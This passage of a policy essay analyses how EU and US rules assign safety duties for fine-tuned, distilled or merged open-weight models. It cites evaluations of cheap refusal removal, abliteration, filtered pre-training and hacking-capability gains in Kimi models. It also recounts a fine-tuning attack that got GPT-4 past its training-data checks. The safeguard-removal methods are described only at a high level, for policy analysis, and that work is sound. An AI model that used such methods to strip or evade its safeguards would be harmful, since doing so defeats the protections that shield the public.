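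In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures had general causes, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early, and specialised training did not fix them. Repeated attempts helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker looking for flaws in published code might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

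### The decision to release gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, along with considerations such as the available safeguards.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "safe to release". The team compared a modified gpt-oss with unmodified rivals. They considered this cautious because modification would probably have improved the rivals too and reduced any lead gpt-oss had. The comparison is a fair way to judge how much danger gpt-oss added, but it is less reassuring about the total danger, because the team's reasoning implies that models already in circulation could do more than their scores suggested.

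A relative standard can also allow more risk over time. If every developer may release a model two points more dangerous than the best open one, ten successive releases could raise the level by 20 points without any single release looking significant. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. The absolute threshold was already close in biology, where OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability.

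OpenAI also designed the tests, ran most of them and decided what the results meant for its own product. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, worked with it on the external biology tests, and the evaluation group METR gave feedback. A legal duty to test would need to require more independence. A provider that wants to release a model has little reason to attack it as hard as it can, and a weak attack can make a dangerous model score as well as a safe one.

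### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place for a modifier to recover, but a provider can try to prevent the model from acquiring that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

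The filtered models matched the ordinary one on general tests. They did no better than chance on questions about threat-related biology when they weren't shown answer choices to compare. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models given safeguards after their initial training.

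The difference was even clearer with harmless fine-tuning, where further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters for dividing responsibility because most modifiers do not want to make a model dangerous. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own notes is less likely to accidentally undo the original provider's work.

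The resistance has only been shown for small modifications. The models had trained on 550 billion tokens, and 305 million is about 0.06% of that. A modifier would have to use 600 times as much text to meet the EU's one-third criterion. The longest attacks took two chips about 17 hours, or roughly $100 at the chip price assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much, but they expect good data to be the greater obstacle, since collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts.

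Filtering also did not stop the models from using the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if a model had a search tool. Safeguards added after training helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds less danger in such cases, because a person who can find the information does not need the model to know it.

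Partial filtering seems much less effective than more complete filtering. OpenAI filtered harmful content out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and also roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets, and found no substantial difference in biology. A provider that reports removing dangerous data should therefore also have to report how much the removal reduced the model's ability.

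### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published a comparison of this kind in October 2026. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of the open-weight Kimi K3 with much more post-training (training after the main pre-training run). During this work, the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in the selected data it used between pre-training and post-training and in its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

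*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models have to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They also moved the model from nearly five points above DeepSeek's to nearly five points below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of keeping open weights from pushing the limits of hacking ability. The company argues that open models also help defenders, for instance by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models, because it rests on an internal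 test. He also points out that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot published the weights in early November.

Moonshot's comparison does not measure how well the cuts would survive fine-tuning, and there is reason to expect them to hold up less well than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot made its cuts to a model that had already been pre-trained. The type of ability may also matter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Finding software flaws depends partly on such facts but also on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

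Judging roughly from the uncut version, someone who restored similar material could perhaps bring the model back towards 90.5%. An ordinary coding company might also raise the score unintentionally, as Moonshot itself did. Anyone who trains K3.1 Pro on programming tasks as heavily as Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 should probably test the result for hacking ability, even if the product is only a code editor.

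### What the EU expects providers to foresee

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives guidance on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. One of these duties is to evaluate models with systemic risk, including open-source ones. Georgetown University's CSET described the code's safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure models against foreseeable harms.

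"Uncensored" models are popular on Hugging Face, so a provider can foresee that people will remove refusals from its model. It could hardly assess the foreseeable harms of publishing the weights without considering what happens when they do.

By contrast, the Commission's one-third criterion rests partly on the view that the original provider of a model with systemic risk could not have foreseen how a very large modification would change the risk. The two positions are compatible if the provider answers for small, predictable modifications and the modifier for large ones, but the size of a modification is a poor guide to how predictable its effects are.

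| Modification | Compute relative to the base model | Could the original provider foresee the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals by brief fine-tuning | About a hundred-thousandth | Yes, by doing it first |
| Distillation from a teacher released later | Under 0.1% in the cases of s1 and the R1-distilled models | Hardly |
| Merging with strangers' fine-tunes | Practically zero | Hardly |
| Large-scale training on code, as for Composer 2 | About 300% | Partly, since better hacking is a likely side effect |

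Providers can also afford to imitate some large modifications. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a budget in the millions of dollars, might be able to exceed the one-third threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples ($4.4 million). The Commission's view is more convincing as a point about purpose and data. A provider can guess that somebody will train its model to hack, but it cannot know what a legitimate company will want the model for two years later.

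The duty to evaluate also does not cover some important base models. Kimi K2.5 seems to have been below the threshold for presumed systemic risk, so the Act probably did not require Moonshot to test what Cursor or anyone else could turn it into.

### Staged releases and government tests in 2026

The Code tells providers to consider phased access, among other measures. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises this as starting with registered users who reach the model through an API, then opening it further if monitoring goes well. Providers can reverse every step except publishing the weights, so an open-weight provider has to learn what it needs to know before it publishes them.

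Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this release as an example for others. Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, so it is partly a developer's account of its own good practice.

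Governments have also tested models before their weights were published. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 after its launch on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The Decoder reported that K3 was well behind the leading US models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that it helped with exploits and attacks without objecting. Its refusals therefore hid little of its hacking ability. But the eleven days between launch and planned publication left little time to study what extensive further training might add.

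Tse and colleagues go further than phased access, and want developers to treat testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release and to give auditors full access to the weights. They say providers should also consider other changes, including pruning, quantisation, distillation and merging. They recommend scaling the testing to how the model compares with the best closed models. One that surpasses them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far behind would need only a simplified evaluation.

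The framework sorts models into three zones. A provider may publish the weights in full only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and its likely modifications, including uncensored versions. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, the provider should restrict or stage the release. If the model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or hacking risks, the provider should suspend the release.

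Because others can improve an open model after release, Tse and colleagues think it should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one. They prefer an overall judgement to a formula, but the basic condition for release can be written as

score before release + largest gain from modification < danger threshold

Suppose the threshold is 70 on a hacking test, and the model scores 55. If the provider's most determined attempt to modify it adds 10 points, the worst known version scores 65 and the provider can publish the weights. The rule thus applies a capability trigger to a model that does not exist yet. Testing also provides the safety margin that Pacchiardi and colleagues doubted anyone could calculate in advance.

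### When a better modification comes later

The largest gain is the least reliable term in that condition, because a provider can only measure the gain from methods it has tried. If somebody later finds a way to add 20 points to the model in the example, its score will reach 75 and the test result will have been wrong. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say that their own attacks show only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave. Wallace and colleagues list changes that might have made gpt-oss more capable, such as more varied training data, better software around the model, and further pre-training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

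Kimi K3 shows how large the error can be. At launch it solved 33.3% of Moonshot's hacking tasks. About three months later, the company had trained it to solve 90.5%, or 81% with the cuts. A provider that had allowed for a gain of 20 or even 40 points would have underestimated how capable the published weights could become. Few modifiers have Moonshot's resources or knowledge of the model, but Cognition had built a commercial coding model on K3 by September, so serious further training by outsiders was a realistic possibility.

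Assumptions about the attacker can also go out of date. In August 2025, OpenAI assumed the attacker would be a team of skilled engineers. The ten-hour experiments showed that AI agents can now fine-tune small models by themselves. A novice using an agent may soon be able to do some of what expert attackers could do in providers' tests.

A provider can repeat its tests as methods improve, and a law could require this for widely used models. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the developer changes its training data, methods or tools, but once weights are published, other people often make the relevant changes. After a bad result, the provider could do little more than warn the public, ask hosting sites to remove dangerous versions and help defenders prepare, because the original weights would remain on other people's computers. After publication, only the modifier can test a new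 version before anyone else has it.

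## US rules on modified models

None of the main US texts on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, clearly requires modifiers to test an ordinary fine-tune before publishing it. Since 2023, US drafters have identified frontier models by training compute, almost always with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. They disagree about when a modifier becomes a developer and how far the original provider is responsible for versions it did not make.

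Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning uses 0.5% of the base model's training compute and costs about $2.1 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. The modified model can carry out cyberattacks that the base model could not.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to a capability trigger. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks. A model met the definition even if its provider had added safeguards to prevent users from using its dangerous abilities.

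This definition suits open-weight models because it depends on what a model could become after modification. Refusals that someone can remove for $130 would not have exempted a model. But the order did not define "easily". Moonshot needed a skilled team and about three months to make Kimi K3 much better at hacking, so it would be hard to call that modification easy.

Until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, the reporting duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government how they trained these models and secured the weights, and report the results of adversarial tests. The order did not specify when someone who modified a model counted as its developer. The modified model in the example fits the definition, but it is unclear whether the company would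 have had to report it.

The order also required the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks of people fine-tuning open-weight models or removing their safeguards. The department's July 2024 report recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### When a fine-tuner became the developer under SB 1047

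The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) went furthest in dividing responsibility between original developers and modifiers. It applied to "covered models", which were trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

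At the assumed prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $63 million, so at first any modification that reached the compute threshold would also have passed the $10 million floor. A state agency could have revised the compute figures from 2027, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation, so the floor would still have protected small modifiers.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 used a relative threshold, much like the EU's, that made a modifier responsible once it had used a quarter as much compute as the base model. The original developer had to give fine-tuners enough information to apply the test. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, summed up this requirement as telling people the compute figure "so we can divide by four". The EU guidelines don't require this disclosure and rely on fallback figures. The final version of SB 1047 removed the need for it by using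 a fixed threshold, which a modifier could check against its own records.

### Covered model derivatives

The bill treated modified versions below the threshold as "covered model derivatives" and left the main duties with the original developer. Derivatives also included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed by means other than fine-tuning.

The clause on fine-tuned copies was badly drafted. It covered fine-tuning with compute "not exceeding three times 10^25 integer or floating point operations", but only if the cost exceeded $10 million. On a literal reading, a cheaper fine-tune was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This would have excluded both the $2.1 million example and a $130 fine-tune that removed refusals. An "abliterated" model, made by editing the weights directly to remove refusals, would probably have been a derivative even if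 it behaved identically to the fine-tuned one.

The legislature very likely did not intend this. A court might have applied "not exceeding" to both the compute and the cost, which would have made every smaller fine-tune a derivative.

The original developer's duties covered several stages:

- Before training, it had to write a safety protocol that explained how its tests assessed "the risks associated with post-training modifications".
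- Before release, it had to take reasonable care to stop the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.
- It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause such harm.
- It had to take reasonable care to make the actions of derivatives traceable to them, as far as this was reasonably possible.

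The testing duty partly made up for the drafting error, because the bill defined post-training modification to include fine-tuning of any size. The original developer in the example would still have had to consider fine-tunes like this one, even if the resulting model was not technically a derivative.

The bill also voided contracts that shifted liability to someone in exchange for access to the model, so an open-weight developer could not simply use its licence to make modifiers liable. If a violation caused harm, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For the base model in the example, which would cost about $417 million to train, these maximums are $42 million and $125 million.

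### The objections and the veto

Meta opposed the bill. So did trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that developers could not predict every use of their models. She also argued that a required shutdown switch would discourage people from building on open models that might later disappear.

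The final text resolved the shutdown objection by limiting the requirement to copies and derivatives the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to shut down models on other people's computers. Supporters also pointed out that the bill affected few companies. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that, apart from some whistleblower protections, it did not apply to people who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. The bill also required only reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law, not a guarantee that nobody would misuse a model.

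Li's objection about prediction is harder to dismiss. An original developer can test for the removal of refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss a year later, but it cannot test for every merge or distillation. Courts could have used the "reasonable care" standard to distinguish between these cases, but nobody could have known exactly where the line was until they had ruled on some. An open-weight developer that faced this uncertainty and could not shift the liability might well have kept its weights private.

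The law firm Pillsbury described a broader debate over whether to regulate models and their developers or the ways people use AI. A rule about uses would hold the person who carried out a cyberattack responsible without requiring a decision about who developed the model, but it would do little to prevent the attack.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His criticism was of compute triggers, and fine-tuned models are an obvious example of the specialised models he described. The veto left California with no rule for either large or specialised models until it passed a narrower law in 2025.

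### SB 53 and substantially modified versions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It is mainly a transparency law and does not use the concept of a derivative model. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model.

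Under SB 53, frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A small developer's report need only cover basic matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Compute determines who the law covers, and capability matters only for developers already covered.

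The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require another report, so each can set its own test. One might use the amount of retraining and another a rise in hacking scores. A developer could adopt the kind of behavioural testing Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, but it could also choose a measure that rarely triggers a report.

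SB 53 also doesn't expressly require developers to test for modifications by others, as SB 1047 would have. A large developer still has to address foreseeable catastrophic risks from deploying its model, and "deploy" includes making a model available for modification. An assessment that ignored easy ways to remove refusals would be hard to defend. But the law mostly requires companies to describe and follow their own policies, and doesn't directly prohibit publishing a dangerous model.

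Many heavily modified models fall below the California law's compute threshold. For example, the total compute for Cursor's Composer 2.5 was an estimated 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and could require another law. In a September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments had removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition and had excluded models below the threshold.

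### Does a fine-tuner inherit the base model's compute?

The example shows an ambiguity in SB 53. The company used only 10^24 FLOP, 1% of the threshold, but the modified model took 2.01 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The model therefore appears to be a frontier model, but it is less clear whether the company is a frontier developer.

The argument for inheritance relies on how the law counts a model's compute. The total includes "the original training run", without requiring that the same company carried it out. Someone who fine-tunes a model also trains it in the ordinary sense. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the technical specifications for frontier models, so the cumulative count arguably applies there too. Courts must also interpret the law "liberally" to achieve its purposes. If a company could avoid every duty by starting from someone else's frontier model, it could make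 that model more dangerous without publishing anything.

The strongest textual evidence against inheritance is the definition of a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use," enough computing power to meet the threshold. The company in the example used 10^24 FLOP, and somebody else used the rest. If training any frontier model were enough, the quoted words would be almost redundant, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law redundant. The rule for counting compute also refers to modifications that "the developer applies", which suggests a company building on its own earlier work.

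The law's purpose also weighs against the broad reading. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but under the broad reading, a hobbyist who spent an afternoon further training a large open-weight model would become a frontier developer. The hobbyist might not know whether the base model had passed 10^26 FLOP.

Lawyers' summaries do not settle the question. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as including cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications, which is consistent with either interpretation. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies that "substantially modify" large models to treat compliance as a near-term priority. This is sensible advice for clients, but it does not show that every modifier is a frontier developer.

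The company in the example is probably not a frontier developer, but the definitions could be clearer. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether people can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Adding a sentence that states whose compute counts would help with both.

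Whether a modifier inherits frontier developer status matters less to small companies than the definition suggests, because the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A small fine-tuner that inherited the status would have to produce a basic report and report serious safety incidents, but would not face that penalty for failing to do so. It would also have to comply with the law's whistleblower protections, which employees can enforce in court. The question matters more to a large retailer or bank that fine-tunes a frontier model and sells access to it.

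The narrow reading creates a gap similar to the one in the EU rules. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result passes California's threshold for a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

### New York removes its distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act initially covered distilled models explicitly. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and to models distilled from them if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

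The first version of the New York State Senate bill defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a "smaller artificial intelligence model with similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition was close to a capability trigger, because the smaller model had to perform about as well as the larger one. It would have covered some distilled models that a test based only on training compute would miss.

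However, the $5 million floor would have excluded the clearest examples, DeepSeek's distilled models and s1. That amount pays for about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at the assumed prices, hundreds of times more than those models needed. The duties also applied only to large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute in total. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would therefore have had none of these duties, even though its model was covered.

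New York then replaced most of this with California's approach. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the distillation clause and the dollar threshold for models. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word, so it leaves the same uncertainty about inherited compute.

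In New York, distillation now matters only through its effect on the compute count. That count probably excludes the compute used to train the teacher, because the student does not result from fine-tuning the teacher's weights and the teacher is not obviously a "preceding" model. If so, New York treats distillation much as the EU does.

The amended Act preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. An original provider could therefore blame a modifier that removed the model's safeguards. But the Act imposes no safety duties on a modifier that is not a frontier developer, so any claim against that modifier would have to rest on other law.

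Illinois has also adopted the 10^26 threshold, in a law that likewise takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The question of inherited compute will probably come up more often as larger models spread. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Each one with open weights is another base model that people can modify, and these definitions might then apply.

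### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace the state rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose sponsors are led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause.

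The bill uses California's 10^26 threshold and cumulative count, but its definition of a frontier developer gives more support for counting the original model's compute towards a fine-tuner's total. The definition covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications", and omits California's wording about what "the person has used". The summary from Trahan's office goes further and defines a developer as any entity that has trained such a model, without mentioning the entity's own compute. A fine-tuner could still argue that "using" refers only to its own training, but it would have less text to rely on than in California.

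This difference matters because, under the FRONTIER Act, any frontier developer that breaks the transparency rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. If the company in the example inherited the base model's compute and published its model without the required report, it could in theory owe more after three days than it spent on the fine-tune. The sponsors may not have intended to reach companies this small, since the bill's heavier duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

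The bill also defines "substantial modification" unusually, as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a feature. A developer that had offered a model only through an API would therefore need to report again before publishing the weights, if that change called for a new risk assessment.

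The definition fits changes to the weights less well. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals may make it much more dangerous without changing how anyone deploys it. The bill also counts the compute used for substantial modifications, although releasing weights involves no training. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria for these modifications, which could resolve some of the confusion. However, the Under Secretary could only raise the compute threshold, not lower it to include smaller models with dangerous abilities.

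The bill's emergency powers come closer to a capability trigger. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from Trahan's office, this would be the only way for federal authorities to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If the base model's compute does not count toward a fine-tuner's total, the fine-tuner may not be a frontier developer, and the government might be unable to use this power against it. This gap is much harder to justify than excluding small modifiers from paperwork, which is reasonable.

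### Other federal proposals

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The threshold would have exempted small modifiers however courts ruled on inherited compute. It would also have exempted a small company that deliberately made a model dangerous.

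Anthropic circulated a draft AI safety bill to congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. For an open-weight model, the government would need to win that case before release, since nobody can recall published weights.

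Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put the company's existing policy ideas into legislative language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Anthropic has since promised revisions.

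A Trump administration executive order on voluntary review of frontier models is more flexible. According to Crowell & Moring, it sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover. The director could in principle choose a modified model for its capabilities, but whoever modified it could decline to take part.

### The example under each text

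The table applies the main texts to the company that fine-tuned a 2 × 10^26 FLOP base model with 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how much compute the company would have to use before it clearly became responsible for the modified model as a developer, and what that compute would cost at the assumed prices.

| Text | Is the company a developer? | Compute needed to make it one clearly |
|---|---|---|
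| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Unclear, though the model fits the definition | More than 10^26 FLOP ($208 million) |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | More than 3 × 10^25 FLOP ($63 million) |
| SB 53 | Probably not | More than 10^26 FLOP ($208 million) |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | More than 10^26 FLOP ($208 million) |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unclear | More than 10^26 FLOP ($208 million) |
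| EU one-third criterion, for comparison | No | More than 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP ($139 million) |

The company's model can carry out new cyberattacks, but this does not affect the company's developer status under any text in the table. Its status would be the same if the fine-tune had only improved the model's Finnish.

The company's obligations could depend more on its other models. SB 53 requires "a frontier developer" to report on a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and does not specify that the existing model must be the developer's own. If the company had already trained a separate model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer regardless of this fine-tune, and would probably have to publish a report on the modified model if the change was substantial. A company without such a model could make the same change and would probably have no obligations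 under the law.

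## Proposals for dividing the duties between provider and modifier

Under most of the US texts and the EU's one-third criterion, a company that spends $2.1 million giving a frontier model new hacking abilities probably has none of a developer's duties for the modified model. Legal scholars and policy researchers have proposed several ways to assign those duties. Nearly all the proposals would give some duties to both the original provider and the modifier, but they differ on who is responsible by default and what shifts that responsibility.

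### Starting with the original provider

Williams and colleagues want governments to start with voluntary guidance for both providers and modifiers, and legal duties for the original provider. Governments might then impose direct duties on modifiers if modified models still caused enough harm.

Modifiers can increase risk, even by accident, by making a model more capable or weakening its safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safety training of both open and closed models. In another experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, evading its checks on training data. Keeping the weights private therefore gives a provider only partial control over modifications.

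The original provider would have to identify which modifications could raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and add safeguards where feasible. Original providers are a sensible place to start because they are few and generally well resourced, and many already do some of this work. Governments can issue guidance without new legislation and use it to try out requirements before making them binding. Courts might also use the guidance to judge whether a developer took reasonable care.

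However, many available safeguards, such as vetting customers and cutting off access, suit only closed models. Williams and colleagues also point out that a company barred from training on certain data could evade the ban by setting up a subsidiary to do the training as a "modifier". They suggest holding responsible whoever has economic control over the work.

If governments did regulate modifiers, the rule would apply only to someone who modifies a model that is already regulated, and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

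- the modifier knowingly changed the model's safeguards in a significant way; or
- the modifier has other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk.

Such reasons could include a warning from the original provider, a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a very high compute threshold, such as 10% of the level at which the law begins to regulate original models. If that level were 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $2.1 million in training. This is still lower than the EU's one-third criterion, which requires at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a base model of that size.

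Under this rule, a modifier would have to register with the authority, describing the base model, the changes and the planned use. It would also have to show either that the changes do not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has reduced the risk enough. To show the first, it could rely on the original provider's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use.

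Aviation works in a similar way. A company that fits new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. Regulators may require a completely new certificate only for extensive changes.

The rule handles deliberate removal of refusals well. Someone who spends $130 to remove a regulated model's refusals would have both duties, because they know what they are changing. Williams and colleagues would allow an exemption if the original provider had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

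Accidental damage is harder to address. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes may weaken its refusals without knowing it. If the hospital never tests the modified model, it may also have no reason to suspect a problem, so the rule gives modifiers some incentive not to test.

The rule could also miss Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a law that regulated only models above that level would not cover Cursor as a modifier, even though Cursor's own training used an estimated 9 to 18 times the suggested threshold. Cursor would have duties only if the law added the base model's compute to Cursor's and treated Cursor as an original developer.

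### Adding a second criterion to compute

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), would keep the EU's one-third criterion but add consequence scanning, a structured review of whom a change could affect and how badly. They take it from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how easily someone would detect them. A modifier would become a provider if

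modification compute > 1/3 × base model's training compute, **or** the scan finds a major new or increased risk.

They considered two simpler rules. One would treat every fine-tune as significant until thorough testing showed otherwise, which they thought too burdensome for small companies. The other would judge significance by compute alone, but they pointed out that even a tiny fine-tune can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly.

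Hacker and Holweg, writing about the Commission's April 2025 draft, supported a clause that the final guidelines lack. Under it, a modifier would also have become a provider if its training took the model's combined compute past 10^25 FLOP. This would have prevented a model from passing the threshold without anyone clearly becoming its provider.

One proposed taxonomy sorts modifications by technique and then allows exceptions based on risk. It labels the larger changes "substantial", a term taken from the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

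| Modification | Usual classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions, or a custom chatbot built from them | Minor | Instructions to deceive or to produce hate speech |
| Letting the model look up documents | Minor | Highly sensitive documents, such as nuclear safety data |
| Brief fine-tuning | Minor | Biased or hateful training data |
| Large-scale fine-tuning, or fine-tuning for a new field | Significant | Extensive evidence that the risk has not grown |
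| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Significant | Tests showing that the risk has not grown |
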